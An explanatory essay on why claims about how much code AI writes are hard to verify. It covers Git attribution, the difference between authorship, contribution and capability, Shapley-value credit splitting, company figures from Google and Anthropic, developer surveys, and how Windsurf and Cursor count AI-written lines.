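# Who wrote the code, the person or the model? Why claims about AI coding ability are hard to verify

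## What it means to say that a model wrote the code

Large language models are programs trained on large amounts of text, including code, that produce new text in response to a request. Programmers use them to write, explain, test and repair code, and most new software is now written by a mixture of people and models. Source code is plain text and carries no mark of who or what wrote it. A claim that AI wrote nine tenths of a company's code, or that a model built a program on its own, must therefore rest on a log, a label, a statistical guess, an experiment or somebody's word. People use such claims to judge how capable the models are and how much they speed programmers up, so it matters how reliable each kind of evidence is.

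### Ways of working, and the records they leave

Programmers keep their code in a version-control system, nearly always Git, which stores the code's history as a chain of commits. Each commit records a set of changes, a named author and a short message. On a shared project, a developer usually proposes changes as a pull request, which puts them up for review. Merging the pull request accepts the changes into the shared codebase. Git takes the author's name from a setting on the machine that makes the commit, and it has no field that records whether a person or a model wrote the code.

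In completion, the lightest use of a model, the developer types half a line, the editor suggests the rest, and a keystroke accepts it. The line then contains both typed and accepted characters, and the commit carries the developer's name. Chat leaves about as little record of the model's part. The developer describes a problem to ChatGPT or a similar service, reads the answer and pastes in some of it, often after changing it. Developers occasionally add a comment crediting the chatbot, but Git doesn't require one.

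A coding agent is a language model that edits files, runs commands and tests, and continues over many steps without a prompt for each. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, instructions, memory and retries. Agents often make commits themselves, and those commits tend to show signs of the agent. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, by default adds a co-author trailer, a line at the end of the commit message that names a second author. *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of agent adoption on the code-hosting site GitHub, uses this trailer to find Claude Code's work. Other signs are dedicated bot accounts and the names agents give to branches, the parallel lines of work in a repository. Even with these signs, *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) sets aside a class of commits that show no clear sign of a human author but cannot be confidently attributed to an agent.

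The signature covers the whole commit, so it does not show which lines came from the agent. If a developer lets the agent edit the files and then commits by hand, the commit has no signature and looks like ordinary human work. *AgentPack* (2025), which gathered 1.8 million code edits by three agents from about six months of public GitHub activity, describes the edits as "co-authored" by agents and humans, which is about as strong a claim as the markers support.

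Several agents can work at once. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes setting 16 copies of Anthropic's model to write a compiler in a shared codebase without active human intervention. Over nearly 2,000 sessions costing $20,000 in usage fees, they produced a 100,000-line compiler that could build the Linux kernel. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a product at OpenAI with about a million lines of code, none of it typed by an engineer. The company's Codex agents opened pull requests, reviewed them, answered the comments and often squashed and merged the result. Squashing combines a string of commits into one, so the false starts drop out of the main history. Human review was optional. In a repository run this way, the people who set the goals need not appear in the record of a change.

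*The Five Levels* (Willison, 2026) describes Dan Shapiro's scale for how a person and a model divide the work of coding. The scale runs from "spicy autocomplete" to the "dark factory", with stages in between where the person still reviews every line and later ones where they mostly manage. The stages differ in what the person does, which Git does not record. Someone who read every line of an agent's commit can publish the same text with the same trailer as someone who read none of it.

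Logging can give a fuller record of who wrote the code. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 agent sessions from developers who had installed a tool that logs each session and attributes each committed line to the person or the agent. The agent wrote virtually all the committed code in 41 percent of sessions, the person wrote all of it in 25 percent, and the remaining third were mixed. These developers were early adopters who agreed to public logging, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. Without logs, it is hard to establish who wrote what. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes AI-generated code, which a model produced entirely, from AI-involved code, which may include human edits. It calls accurately isolating the AI-generated kind in complex real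 codebases "difficult if not impossible".

### Three questions in one sentence

Suppose, though, that a perfect log existed. The sentence "the model wrote this code" would still run together three questions.

The claim that a model wrote the code can be about authorship, contribution or capability. The authorship share is the fraction of a body of code whose text a model produced. Calculating it requires an attribution rule, which credits each line, byte or commit to a person or a model, and a denominator, which is the body of code being counted. A person's or a model's contribution is the difference they made to the result, compared with what would have happened without them. Capability concerns what the model could have done with less help, and claims about it are meaningful only under stated conditions, including how much a human helps.

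A model can write all of someone's code while contributing almost nothing. A commenter on the forum LessWrong gave the example of someone who writes 100 percent of their code with a three-year-old model by specifying everything in such detail that they are almost typing it themselves. The model's authorship share would be total, but it would save the person almost no work, and would slow them down if dictating took longer than typing. As evidence of capability, the exercise would show only that an old model can follow very detailed instructions.

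Few people would work this way, so real figures will rarely be that uninformative. But the case shows that an authorship share alone can't establish a productivity gain. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from autumn 2025, likewise says that nobody knows how to convert company percentages into a speed-up for engineers, partly because models make it easy to produce many lines of little value.

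In the reverse of dictation, the person types and the model supplies the ideas. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) describes two hypothetical students. One types every word of an essay after a model has proposed the central thesis and restructured key paragraphs. The other dictates every goal and constraint, using the model "merely as a typist". Counting typed words would wrongly credit the first student with the larger contribution. A programmer who retypes a model's solution from another screen is in the first student's position.

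Kim and colleagues tried to separate shaping the goal from carrying it out in 638 real chat logs, 177 of them about programming. A language model split each conversation into small actions, labelled each action as one or the other, and judged which actions had influenced which requirements. In manual checks, these steps were over 90 percent accurate. Depending on the type of task, people did 75 to 89 percent of the shaping and models did 96 to 99 percent of the execution. The models' authorship share for these chats would therefore probably be very high, although users gave most of the direction. Models did more of the shaping as the goals became more specific, and in data analysis they introduced more requirements than users did. Many of the logs come from models as old as GPT-4, so the percentages may well have changed since.

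The share of code a model writes can stay the same while its capability changes. Codex typed all of the code for the OpenAI product throughout, but what it could do unaided changed a great deal. Lopopolo reports that progress was slow at first, and blames an underspecified environment. The engineers spent the following months adding tools, structure and documentation, until Codex could take a single prompt from a reported bug to a merged fix. Newer models may also have helped. Lopopolo warns against assuming that the result would carry over to another repository without similar investment. For related reasons, a model's score on a coding test depends on the harness around it.

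### Work that leaves no lines

In *If AI Writes All the Code, What Do the Programmers Do?*, Skarupke (2026) describes one code change step by step. The change was to a graphics-chip routine for matrix multiplication that ran slowly on certain inputs, and he estimates that the finished version was "95% written by AI". His colleagues had noticed the slowness, and he confirmed it with benchmarks before asking a model anything. An AI then found the relevant lines and called the team's theory of the cause plausible. Skarupke read the code himself, decided the theory was largely wrong, and proposed a new one, which the AI also agreed with. His first fix froze the program. The AI explained why, suggested storing the missing information in an unused slot of memory, and wrote a fix that worked immediately. Later he asked for more ideas, had two of them built, and kept the smaller one. He also decided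 which assumption about the hardware the code could rely on, and simplified the last version by hand.

Very little of that story is recoverable from the finished change. The human inputs that leave no lines of their own in the code include at least these:

- Choosing the problem. Skarupke's routine gave correct results, and somebody had to decide that its slowness was worth several days.
- The specification. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, forecast in March 2025 that AI would soon write 90 percent of code, he added that the programmer would still have to specify the conditions and the overall design, as Redwood Research's transcript shows.
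- Tests, in the sense of deciding what counts as working. At OpenAI the engineers turned users' feedback into acceptance criteria and validated the outcomes, while Codex typed the test files.
- Corrections. In the Claude Code sessions that Baumann and colleagues studied, users interrupted the agent or pushed back on about half of all prompts. A commit keeps the corrected version and loses the correction.
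- Picking one of several attempts. The rejected ones vanish, and with them the evidence that it took more than one.
- Review, including the decision to leave something alone. Lopopolo's team at one time gave every Friday to cleaning up poor agent output.
- The human code in the model's training data. Lopopolo's team favoured technologies that people call "boring", in part because they were well represented there.

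Even when a specification or test is a file in the repository with its own author, counting the lines of the accompanying code doesn't show how that file affected the code.

Some developers describe their own part in the work. Willison quotes the developer of wrapture, a new tool for tracing Python programs, who credits every line to an AI assistant "working under my direction" and denies that the code came from a one-shot prompt. A harness can supply some of this human input automatically. *Harness Engineering*, a commentary on Martin Fowler's website, describes harnesses as attempts to make explicit what experienced developers bring to the work. A model that runs unattended for hours may therefore be drawing on a good deal of experience that people wrote down beforehand.

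Models also do work that leaves no lines in the code. In Skarupke's case that work included locating the code, diagnosing the frozen program and suggesting ideas he did not use. A second model warned of a possible fault, which led to an extra repair that became unnecessary once he settled the assumption about the hardware. Such help is not unusual. In a quarter of Baumann and colleagues' sessions, people wrote all the committed code, so an authorship count would give the model no credit, but the agent still helped them understand the codebase, find bugs or handle Git. Across all sessions, understanding existing code was the most common specific request, at 18.2 percent of prompts.

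Rejected designs are harder to weigh. Baumann and colleagues found that only 59.4 percent of the code agents produced reached a commit. Some of the rest was waste, but some probably helped users see what they wanted. Kim and colleagues hand-sorted a small sample of requirements that users had introduced under the model's influence, and found that about 60 percent came after the model had delivered a draft or other material for the user to react to.

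Asking the people involved helps little. Kim and colleagues showed ten participants an analysis of their own conversations, and the participants' estimates of who had contributed what shifted by nearly 2 points on a 5-point scale. The sample is small, but a shift that large suggests that users have only a rough idea of their own contribution. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026), a position paper on accountability, accepts that indirect effects like these make the two contributions hard to tell apart by looking only at the output. It adds that even a complete trace would not settle who is responsible when a judgement shaped by AI causes harm.

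### Dividing the credit

Even if all of those hidden inputs were known, we could not divide the credit for a program between the person and the model by arithmetic alone. In an invented example, a person working alone completes a task with probability 0.3, the model alone with probability 0.2, and the two together with probability 0.9.

The obvious way to measure a contribution is to remove one party and see how far the chance of success falls. Removing the person lowers it from 0.9 to 0.2, a loss of 0.7, and removing the model lowers it from 0.9 to 0.3, a loss of 0.6. Both figures are correct, but they add up to 1.3, which is more than the 0.9 to be divided. It is accurate to credit either party with most of the success, because most of it depends on having both.

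Measuring a contribution by removing it can also give too little credit. *Shapley values* (2019), an essay on dividing credit for charitable work, uses the example of Newton and Leibniz, who invented calculus at roughly the same time. If either man were removed, the world would still have calculus, so each gets no credit. The same thing happens with code when a competent programmer and a strong model could each have finished a routine task alone.

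The standard repair comes from the theory of cooperative games. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, defines a participant's value by imagining that the participants arrive one at a time in a random order, with every order equally likely. Each newcomer adds something to what those already present could achieve, and the newcomer's value is the average of that addition over all the orders. In symbols, if v(S) is what a group S can achieve and P is the set of participants who arrived before participant i, then the value of i is the expected size of v(P with i) − v(P). A person and a model can arrive in only two orders:

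| Order of arrival | The person adds | The model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Person, then model | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Model, then person | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The person gets 0.5 and the model 0.4, for a total of 0.9. Equivalently, each party gets what it could do alone plus half of the remaining 0.4, which neither could produce alone. Who typed the code doesn't affect the shares. In Shapley's first example, a landlord who does no work gets a share of the crop because the peasants' labour yields nothing without his field. If each peasant adds the same amount to the harvest, the landlord's share is half the crop.

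Shapley's split is the only one that meets four conditions. The shares add up to the total (efficiency). Participants who add the same amount to every group get the same share (symmetry). A participant who never adds anything gets nothing (nullity). The credit for two projects taken together equals the sum of the credit for each (additivity). These conditions give the number a principled basis, but a different choice of conditions gives a different number. *It Pays to Brag?* (Doron-Arad and Mossel, 2026), which discusses credit for software among other intellectual work, finds additivity harder to defend than efficiency and nullity. It describes another rule, which divides the total equally among everyone who adds something to at least one group. In the example, this rule gives the person and the model 0.45 each. Of the four conditions, it breaks only additivity.

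Doron-Arad and Mossel also prove that fair credit can reward the wrong work. Suppose a programmer can either build a poor version of a feature by herself or deliver a good version that depends entirely on someone else's library. Under efficiency, nullity and additivity, or even a weaker form of additivity, she earns credit only for the poor version, so she will build that one if she works for credit. The same argument applies if a model replaces the library. *Shapley values II* (2020) goes further and outlines an impossibility theorem for dividing value, similar to Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no voting rule can meet a short list of reasonable demands.

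The shares also depend on who counts as a participant. *Shapley values* works through a vaccination campaign in which a charity's share falls from 250,000 people vaccinated to about 45,000 when the government counts as ten separate bodies instead of one. In the invented example, if the harness counts as a separate participant, and neither the model nor the harness is any use without the other, the person's share falls from 0.5 to about 0.43, and the model and the harness get about 0.23 each, although the work is the same. If people built the harness, the share the human side can claim rises from 0.5 to about 0.67 of the 0.9.

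The larger obstacle is that hardly anyone observes the inputs. The calculation needs a figure for every possible group, which means three figures for a person and a model, and seven if the harness counts separately. A finished program shows only that this person and this model succeeded together once. That is compatible with almost any success rate, and it doesn't show how either would have done alone.

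Skarupke is about as well placed as anybody to guess how much the models contributed, and his guesses depend heavily on what counts as the result. He thinks they saved him a day, since the change took four days and would once have taken five. He also thinks it "somewhat likely" that he would have arrived at the same final code without AI, so the models may have contributed nothing to the code itself. He says he understands the routine less well than if he had done it all himself, so their contribution to his understanding may have been negative.

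Experiments can supply some of the missing figures. Comparing developers working with and without a model gives an estimate of uplift, the change in speed or output from using it (in the example, the increase from 0.3 to 0.9). Testing the model alone gives an estimate of the 0.2. But the two kinds of study usually use different tasks, harnesses and model versions, so together they seldom provide all the figures for any one piece of software.

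## Published figures for the share of code written by AI

Companies almost never publish the numbers such a calculation needs. They publish an authorship share instead, such as a quarter, half or 75 percent of the code. Most of these percentages come from a single sentence on an earnings call or in an interview. That sentence usually omits the attribution rule, the denominator or the unit, which may be characters, lines or whole changes.

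### Google

Google has released the longest series of figures. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, gave the first on an earnings call in October 2024 (Google, 2024) and updated it the next spring (Alphabet, *2025 Q1 Earnings Call*, 2025). Anat Ashkenazi, the chief financial officer, gave the autumn figure (Alphabet, *2025 Q3 Earnings Call*, 2025), and Computer Weekly quotes her from the following quarter's call. Pichai announced the 75 percent figure in April 2026, around the time of the company's Cloud Next conference (Kanchwala, *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated*, 2026).

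| Date | Figure | Wording | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | More than 25% | "all new code", "generated by AI, then reviewed and accepted by engineers" | Google |
| April 2025 | Well over 30% | checked-in code that "involves people accepting AI-suggested solutions" | Alphabet |
| October 2025 | Nearly 50% | "all code generated by AI" | Alphabet |
| Early 2026 | About 50% | "our code", "written by coding agents" | Computer Weekly |
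| April 2026 | 75% | "all new code", "AI-generated and approved by engineers" | Kanchwala |

The wording of the figures changes as they rise from 25 to 75 percent, so they may not form a single series. Code "generated by AI" suggests a count of the characters or lines that a model produced. Code that "involves people accepting AI-suggested solutions" could instead be a count of changes, in which a 200-line change with one accepted suggestion counts the same as a change the model wrote entirely. Pichai used the first description for the 25 percent figure in October 2024 and the second when he recalled it six months later. On the second occasion he was answering an analyst's question, so he may just have been speaking loosely. Ashkenazi's "coding agents" is also hard to take literally. A few months earlier she had credited nearly half the code to AI in general, and agents are unlikely to have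 replaced every other kind of AI assistance by the next call. Google also used a weaker verb in a list of ways its staff use AI, writing that AI "helps generate" 30 percent of new code.

Google's engineers have defined the share of code written with AI more precisely than its executives have. In June 2024, *AI in software engineering at Google* (Chandra and Tabachnyk, 2024) defined the share of code created with AI code completion as the number of characters developers accept from AI suggestions, divided by the total of those characters and the ones developers type. By this measure, which excludes pasted text, the share was 50 percent. Four months later, Pichai told investors the share was a little over a quarter, so he was almost certainly using a different measure.

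Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features*, give a later version, which puts most pastes into the denominator:

AI share = accepted characters ÷ (accepted + typed + pasted characters)

The formula leaves out pastes of 1,000 characters or more and pastes of whole files. Over four weeks in March 2025, it gave an AI share of 28.7 percent. With all pastes removed from the denominator, the share for the same weeks was 70.6 percent. The two figures imply that, of every 100 characters counted in the first calculation, Google's developers pasted about 59, typed about 12 and accepted about 29 from AI suggestions.

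Whether the pastes belong in the count depends on where they came from. Moving a function from one file to another creates no new code, so counting the move makes the AI share of new code look too low. Counting a pasted chatbot answer also lowers the AI share, even though a model wrote the text. Neither version of the formula separates these cases.

The measure that includes pastes fits Pichai's 2025 statements fairly well. It was 28.7 percent in March, and he said "well over 30%" in April. Google's AI features other than completion could account for the difference. But Tabachnyk and colleagues do not say that the executives' figures come from their formula, and the match may be a coincidence.

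The 75 percent figure was probably not calculated with either formula. Both formulas describe suggestions that a developer accepts while working in an editor, and the published results cover only completion. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) reports that by April 2026 Pichai was calling Google's way of working "truly agentic", with engineers supervising agents. An agent that edits thirty files and sends the result for review doesn't offer its code one suggestion at a time, so a figure that includes its work needs a different rule. Google is also unlikely to have gone back to leaving out pastes. That would have put its share at about 70 percent a year earlier, and the paste-free share was already well above the 50 percent that Pichai gave for the previous autumn.

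Pichai's statement therefore doesn't make clear whether the "new code" in the 75 percent figure includes tests, configuration files, moved code, and files that older, non-AI programs generate automatically. He also doesn't say how Google credits a line that an agent drafts and an engineer rewrites. "Approved by engineers" adds little information about human involvement, since Google's engineers review all code before it enters the shared codebase, whoever wrote it. Tabachnyk and colleagues define a change at Google as one that has been through code review.

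In June 2025, when Google's AI share was about 30 percent, Pichai estimated that AI had raised engineering velocity by 10 percent, according to the news site 9to5Google. If that 30 percent had taken engineers no time and had been as hard to write as the rest, they would have had only 70 percent of the work left. They could then have produced 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.43 times as much, a gain of 43 percent. Pichai's estimate was less than a quarter of that, probably because engineers spend time reviewing and correcting suggestions, and because a large part of their job isn't writing code. The code they accepted from AI may also have been easier to write than the rest.

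*Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz* (Fraga, 2026) reports that by October 2026 Pichai was saying the percentage had lost its relevance and that Google now tracked productivity and quality. Whatever Google's motive was, there is good reason to drop the percentage because it cannot go above 100, so it stops registering change just as agents take on longer and harder tasks.

### Microsoft, Meta, Snap and OpenAI

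Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in April 2025 that software had written perhaps 20 to 30 percent of the code in the company's repositories for some of its projects. Reports often compare this with Google's figure from the same month, which was also around 30 percent. Taken literally, though, Nadella's figure describes the code Microsoft had, while Google's describes the code it was adding. These two measures can differ greatly. If a company has 10 million lines of code, all written by people, and adds 1 million lines in a year, half of them from a model, the AI share of new code is 50 percent, but the AI share of the whole codebase is only about 4.5 percent (500,000 of 11 million lines).

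Nadella's figure of 20 to 30 percent probably referred to recent code or recent projects. Microsoft is decades old, and it would have been extraordinary for a model to have written that much of all the code in its repositories by early 2025. He also credited "software", which could include conventional code generators that long predate language models. He limited the figure to some projects without naming them, so nobody outside Microsoft can use it to calculate a share for the whole company.

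Meta's target for 2026 is a share of engineers. The company expects 65 percent of them to use AI for more than 75 percent of the code they commit. Semafor describes this as aiming for "similar levels" to Google, but the target doesn't directly set the share of code across the company. If all engineers commit the same amount, that share could be as low as about 49 percent, with 65 percent of engineers just above the threshold and the rest using no AI, or it could be close to 100 percent. Using AI for a piece of code is also a looser condition than having AI write it. Snap has reported the same percentage, but its figure is the share of new code that AI generates.

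Reports put the share at OpenAI at about 80 percent. That is close to the figure Anthropic published in 2026, but the two can't be compared because the OpenAI figure circulates without its date, unit or denominator. The figure for the product Lopopolo describes is much clearer, at 100 percent of the code in one repository, but it doesn't help much in estimating the share at OpenAI as a whole.

### Amodei's forecast and Anthropic's count

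Anthropic's figures began with a forecast Amodei made in March 2025, which gave people a reason to check them. He expected AI to be writing 90 percent of code in three to six months. He hedged more about twelve months, saying "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it. He did not say whose code he meant.

Six months later, in September, he put the share at Anthropic at "70, 80, 90%", according to Redwood Research's record of his statements. The forecast would be right at 90% but clearly wrong at 70%. In October he told Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and a number of companies it works with, and journalists reported that answer. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all the code at Anthropic, Amodei replied, "On many teams", but "not uniformly".

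Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the Redwood Research piece, took the forecast to be about Anthropic alone, the reading most favourable to Amodei, and still concluded that it had failed. He estimated that models wrote around 90 percent of merged lines on a minority of teams and about 50 percent across the company. If the count included all useful code, even scripts run once and thrown away, he thought the share would be closer to 90 percent than to 50. For these estimates he drew on Amodei's own words and private conversations with Anthropic employees, because he had no count of lines.

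Amodei's second answer and Greenblatt's estimate can both be true. Suppose a company has ten teams that each merge the same number of lines. If models write 90 percent of the code on four teams and 25 percent on the other six, the company average is 51 percent. It would then be fair to say that models write 90 percent of the code on "many teams", but badly misleading to use that figure for the whole company.

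The scripts matter even more than the teams. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company merges 100,000 lines of code in a month, half of them AI-written, and its staff also produce 400,000 lines of one-off scripts.

| Code | Total lines | AI-written lines | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged | 100,000 | 50,000 | 50% |
| One-off scripts | 400,000 | 390,000 | 97.5% |
| Both together | 500,000 | 440,000 | 88% |

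Counting the scripts raises the headline figure from 50 to 88 percent without changing the merged code, so 88 percent overstates the AI-written share of the company's product by 38 points. The effect also tends to grow with use. When a model makes throwaway plots and test tools very easy to produce, people ask for many more of them, and the kind of code that models write most easily makes up more of the total. The company may still have employed at least as many programmers and taken at least as long to finish its main product.

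Counting only merged lines can miss valuable work, because much of an AI company's work consists of experiments, and the code for a valuable experiment may never be merged. Greenblatt says he would ideally include some of this code, but that it is hard to measure. His rule for judging the forecast covered the kind of code that human employees write or might have written. It excluded code that models produce during their own training, as well as synthetic data, which is material generated for training other models. It included code that nobody would have bothered to write without AI, as long as it was the kind a person might write. Such code can therefore increase the amount of merged code, as it does with the scripts.

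By the arithmetic used above for Google, if AI really wrote 90 percent of the code, engineers would have a tenth of the work left and be ten times as productive. Greenblatt guessed that the real gain would be less than a factor of two. He pointed to the low-value lines that models make easy to produce, and to staff who might be using AI as much as possible just to learn it or to test their employer's product.

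Greenblatt proposed that Anthropic put the number in a system card, the document that an AI company publishes with a new model to describe its abilities, risks and test results. Anthropic would also explain exactly how it had measured the share and what the share included. Greenblatt said he believed specific, precise claims in Anthropic's system cards because more mechanisms guard against false statements there than in an interview. He trusted Amodei's offhand remarks much less, particularly where Amodei had an incentive to sound right. He admitted that a system card was a slightly odd place for the figure and was open to any other document that Anthropic updated regularly. His argument seems only partly sound to me. Someone is more likely to have checked a number in a formal document, but outsiders still can't check it themselves.

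In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude had authored more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026. A footnote defines this as the share of lines merged to production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. It adds that the company's leaders have publicly estimated 90 percent or more, a figure that includes scripts and experimental code. The two figures therefore have different denominators, the distinction Greenblatt had drawn the previous autumn.

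The footnote gives two reasons to think that 80 percent is too low. The system that attributes lines to Claude has gaps, and the lines it doesn't attribute to Claude include auto-generated code and other material that no person wrote by hand. For example, if 82 of every 100 merged lines were Claude's, 9 came from conventional code generators and 9 came from people, Claude's share would be 82 percent of all lines but 90 percent (82 of 91) of the lines that either Claude or a person wrote. Anthropic does not give the real split, so the size of this correction is unknown.

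The report provides much of what Greenblatt asked for. It is an official written document, and it gives the unit, the date, the denominator and the direction of two known errors. It does not explain how the attribution works, how large the gaps are, or who gets the credit when an engineer edits Claude's line. It also does not break the figure down by team, a distinction that was central to Amodei's October statement. Anthropic refers readers to a system card for more on the method behind a staff poll elsewhere in the report, but for the code share it provides only the footnote.

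The attribution rule matters most at the start of the series. Anthropic says the share was in the low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025. At Google, a month after that release, accepted completions made up 29 or 71 percent of characters, depending on how pasted text is counted. Anthropic's engineers may have used less AI in their code, but Anthropic's report also describes staff in those years copying snippets from a chatbot into their editors. If the attribution system could not recognise pasted code, some of the later rise came from agents leaving better records, though the rise is too large for that to explain all of it.

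The report's other widely quoted figure is that Anthropic's engineers now merge eight times as much code as before, but the report uses two baselines. The introduction compares today's output with that of 2021 to 2025, while the main text compares the second quarter of 2026 with 2024. Output per engineer was flat until the end of 2024 and rose during 2025, so an average that includes 2025 is higher than the 2024 figure. The two comparisons therefore shouldn't give exactly the same multiple, though rounding may hide the difference.

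Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality, and that the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Staff who were polled estimated a smaller gain for themselves. Some of the extra code comes from work that would not otherwise have been done, such as exploratory tools and clean-up that teams had put off for years. The company says it does not reward people for the number of lines they write, which removes one obvious reason to pad the count.

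Comparing the two figures gives a rough check on both. If an engineer used to merge 100 lines a day and now merges 800, with exactly 80 percent attributed to Claude, the other 160 lines exceed the engineer's entire earlier output. Yet Anthropic says that engineers now mostly direct and review instead of typing. Either people are also writing more code by hand, which seems unlikely, or many of the 160 lines are auto-generated or are Claude's work that the attribution system missed. Claude's share would have to be 87.5 percent for the remaining lines to stay at 100 a day. The calculation is loose, since "more than 80%" could mean 85 percent and the eightfold figure describes a typical engineer, but it supports Anthropic's view that its 80 percent figure is conservative.

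The example also shows why writing 80 percent of the code doesn't mean that a model has taken over 80 percent of the work people used to do. Most of Claude's 640 lines have no counterpart in the 100 lines the engineer used to write.

In autumn 2025, Greenblatt expected the share of code written by AI to reach 90 percent, on a reasonable definition, nine to fifteen months after March 2025, or between December 2025 and June 2026. Anthropic's count for May 2026 falls near the end of that window. The AI share of merged lines, as Anthropic reports them, had passed 80 percent by then, but the company had not shown that it had reached 90. With auto-generated lines removed, the share may already have reached 90 percent. Amodei's forecast of three to six months was too short on either count, though he was right that the share would rise and was much closer than someone who expected it to stay in single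 digits.

### What developers estimate

Company figures come from firms that build or heavily promote AI tools, so they are a poor guide to programming in general. Surveys reach a wider group but rely on people's estimates. Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, surveyed 1,149 technology professionals who wrote code or managed developers. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that respondents estimated AI had "generated or significantly assisted" an average of 42 percent of the code they committed or contributed in 2025.

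That is not far below Google's 50 percent for the autumn of the same year, but the category is broader. A function that a developer typed after a long discussion with a chatbot counts as "significantly assisted", but it would count as the person's work if accepted characters were measured. Respondents also had to decide for themselves how much help was significant, so two people with identical habits could give quite different answers.

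An average over respondents also differs from a share of code. Suppose one developer commits 1,000 lines, 10 percent of them with AI, and another commits 9,000 lines, 90 percent of them with AI. The average of their answers is 50 percent, but the AI share of their combined code is 82 percent (8,200 of 10,000 lines). If heavy users of AI commit more code than others, as the rise in output at Anthropic suggests they might, a survey average will understate the AI share of the respondents' code.

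The answers also depend on memory. Hardly anyone tracks which lines came from a model over a year, and Kim and colleagues' participants were unsure of their own contribution even in single conversations. Sonar's 42 percent is reasonable evidence that AI contributed to a large part of its respondents' code in 2025, but much weaker evidence that the true share was closer to 42 percent than to 30 or 60. EconoTimes correctly describes the industry-wide share as unmeasured.

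## How coding tools count their own output

A coding tool can track how much code the model wrote more accurately than its users can remember. The model's text passes through the editor, which can log it and later check how much of it reached a commit. Windsurf and Cursor, two AI code editors, both do this and show their customers the result as a percentage.

Windsurf and Cursor use different methods to identify code written by the model. Windsurf tracks edits as they happen and labels text by whether the developer typed it or accepted it from the AI. Cursor keeps a list of the lines its AI has produced and checks later commits for the same lines.

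### Windsurf's percentage of code written

Windsurf's maker, once called Codeium, is now part of Cognition, and Amplifying's *Windsurf (now Devin Desktop)* gives the editor's new name. Cognition's *What is Percentage of Code Written (PCW)?* sets out the formula:

percentage of code written = 100 × W ÷ (W + D)

W is the number of new bytes that came from accepted AI output, and D is the number that the developer typed by hand. A byte is one character in most code. AI output includes completions, code generated by a command, and edits by Cascade, Windsurf's agent. The editor counts both when the developer commits, so AI text deleted before then adds nothing to W. If Cascade writes 900 bytes, and the developer deletes 300 of them and types 100 new ones before committing, W is 600, D is 100 and the percentage is about 86.

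Some text, such as large pastes and moved files, counts for neither the person nor the model. Documentation counts, although it isn't code that runs. Deleting old code earns no credit, even when that was the valuable part of the work. The editor doesn't track code from one session to the next, so AI code that somebody rewrites a week after the commit stays in the total.

Cognition acknowledges that the code counted in W is mostly easy and repetitive. It says such code is commonly ten to a hundred times as long as the core logic, which takes a disproportionate amount of the developer's time. If the repetitive code is ten times as long, and the developer writes all of the core logic while the AI writes the rest, the formula gives 91 percent.

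Cognition tells customers to expect at least 85 percent, and often 95 or more. Among its own staff the figure was 94 percent overall. It was 95 in the Windsurf editor, 94 in a plugin that also has the agent, and 41 in the plugins without one. The plugins without an agent can have supplied only a few percent of the bytes, or the total would have been lower. Cognition attributes the gap to the greater value of agents, but some of it probably comes from the formula. A developer who works through an agent types mostly into a chat box, and those words don't count towards D because they aren't code. D can therefore fall to almost nothing while the person types as much as before.

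### O'Connell's tests

In 2026 William O'Connell tested the counter on small pieces of code whose origin he knew. For one line of 49 characters, it credited 46 bytes to the person and 50 to the AI. The 50 probably includes the invisible character that ends the line. The two counts add up to 96 bytes, nearly twice the length of the line, so the counter must have credited much of the same text to both.

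He also compared two nearly identical files, one written by a person and one by the AI. A fair count would have put the AI's share at about 50 percent. Windsurf counted 199 bytes for the person and 420 for the AI, an AI share of 68 percent.

Text that he pasted was credited to neither him nor the model, in line with Cognition's published rule excluding pastes. Leaving them out can change the AI share a great deal, as at Google.

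When the AI moved code that O'Connell had written by hand, the tool counted that code as the AI's. A developer who moves a file adds nothing to either count, but an agent that moves the same text can add all of it to W. Each time an agent reorganises a codebase, some human code may therefore be counted as AI code, even if the agent writes nothing new.

These few small tests by one person can't show how large the errors are over months of ordinary work, but they allow a rough estimate of how much the errors could matter. In the two-file test, the counter credited the AI with about 2.1 times as many bytes as the person for almost the same text. If that bias held everywhere, a reading of 50 percent would mean the AI's true share was about 32 percent, and a reading of 95 percent would mean it was about 90 percent. A bias of that size would badly distort comparisons between teams in the middle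 of the range, but it couldn't produce a reading of 95 percent for a team that typed most of its own code.

### Cursor's line signatures

Cursor attributes code line by line. According to Cursor's *Usage Analytics*, the editor stores a signature for every line that its completion feature or its agent suggests. When the same author later commits code, the editor compares the signatures of the committed lines with the stored ones. It labels matching lines "Cursor AI" and the rest "Other". The comparison runs on the developer's computer, and switching off the co-author trailer doesn't affect it.

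Cursor's *AI Code Tracking API* calculates "Other", its count of non-AI lines, by subtracting the AI lines from the total, with a floor of zero. In its sample commit of 120 added lines, completions account for 50 and the agent for 40, which leaves 30. Those 30 could include lines the developer typed, an answer pasted from ChatGPT, the work of another company's agent, or files generated by a conventional program. Reading "Other" as "human" will overstate the human share wherever a team uses more than one AI tool.

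On O'Connell's two-file test, Cursor reported 52.6 percent, far closer to an even split than Windsurf's 68 percent. It did much worse with a 100-line file he pasted in, crediting the whole file to the AI after the quotation marks were changed. Changing the quotation mark style usually doesn't affect what a program does, but it changes the text of a line and therefore its signature. If the agent rewrites the file to make the change, every line in the new version can match the agent's log.

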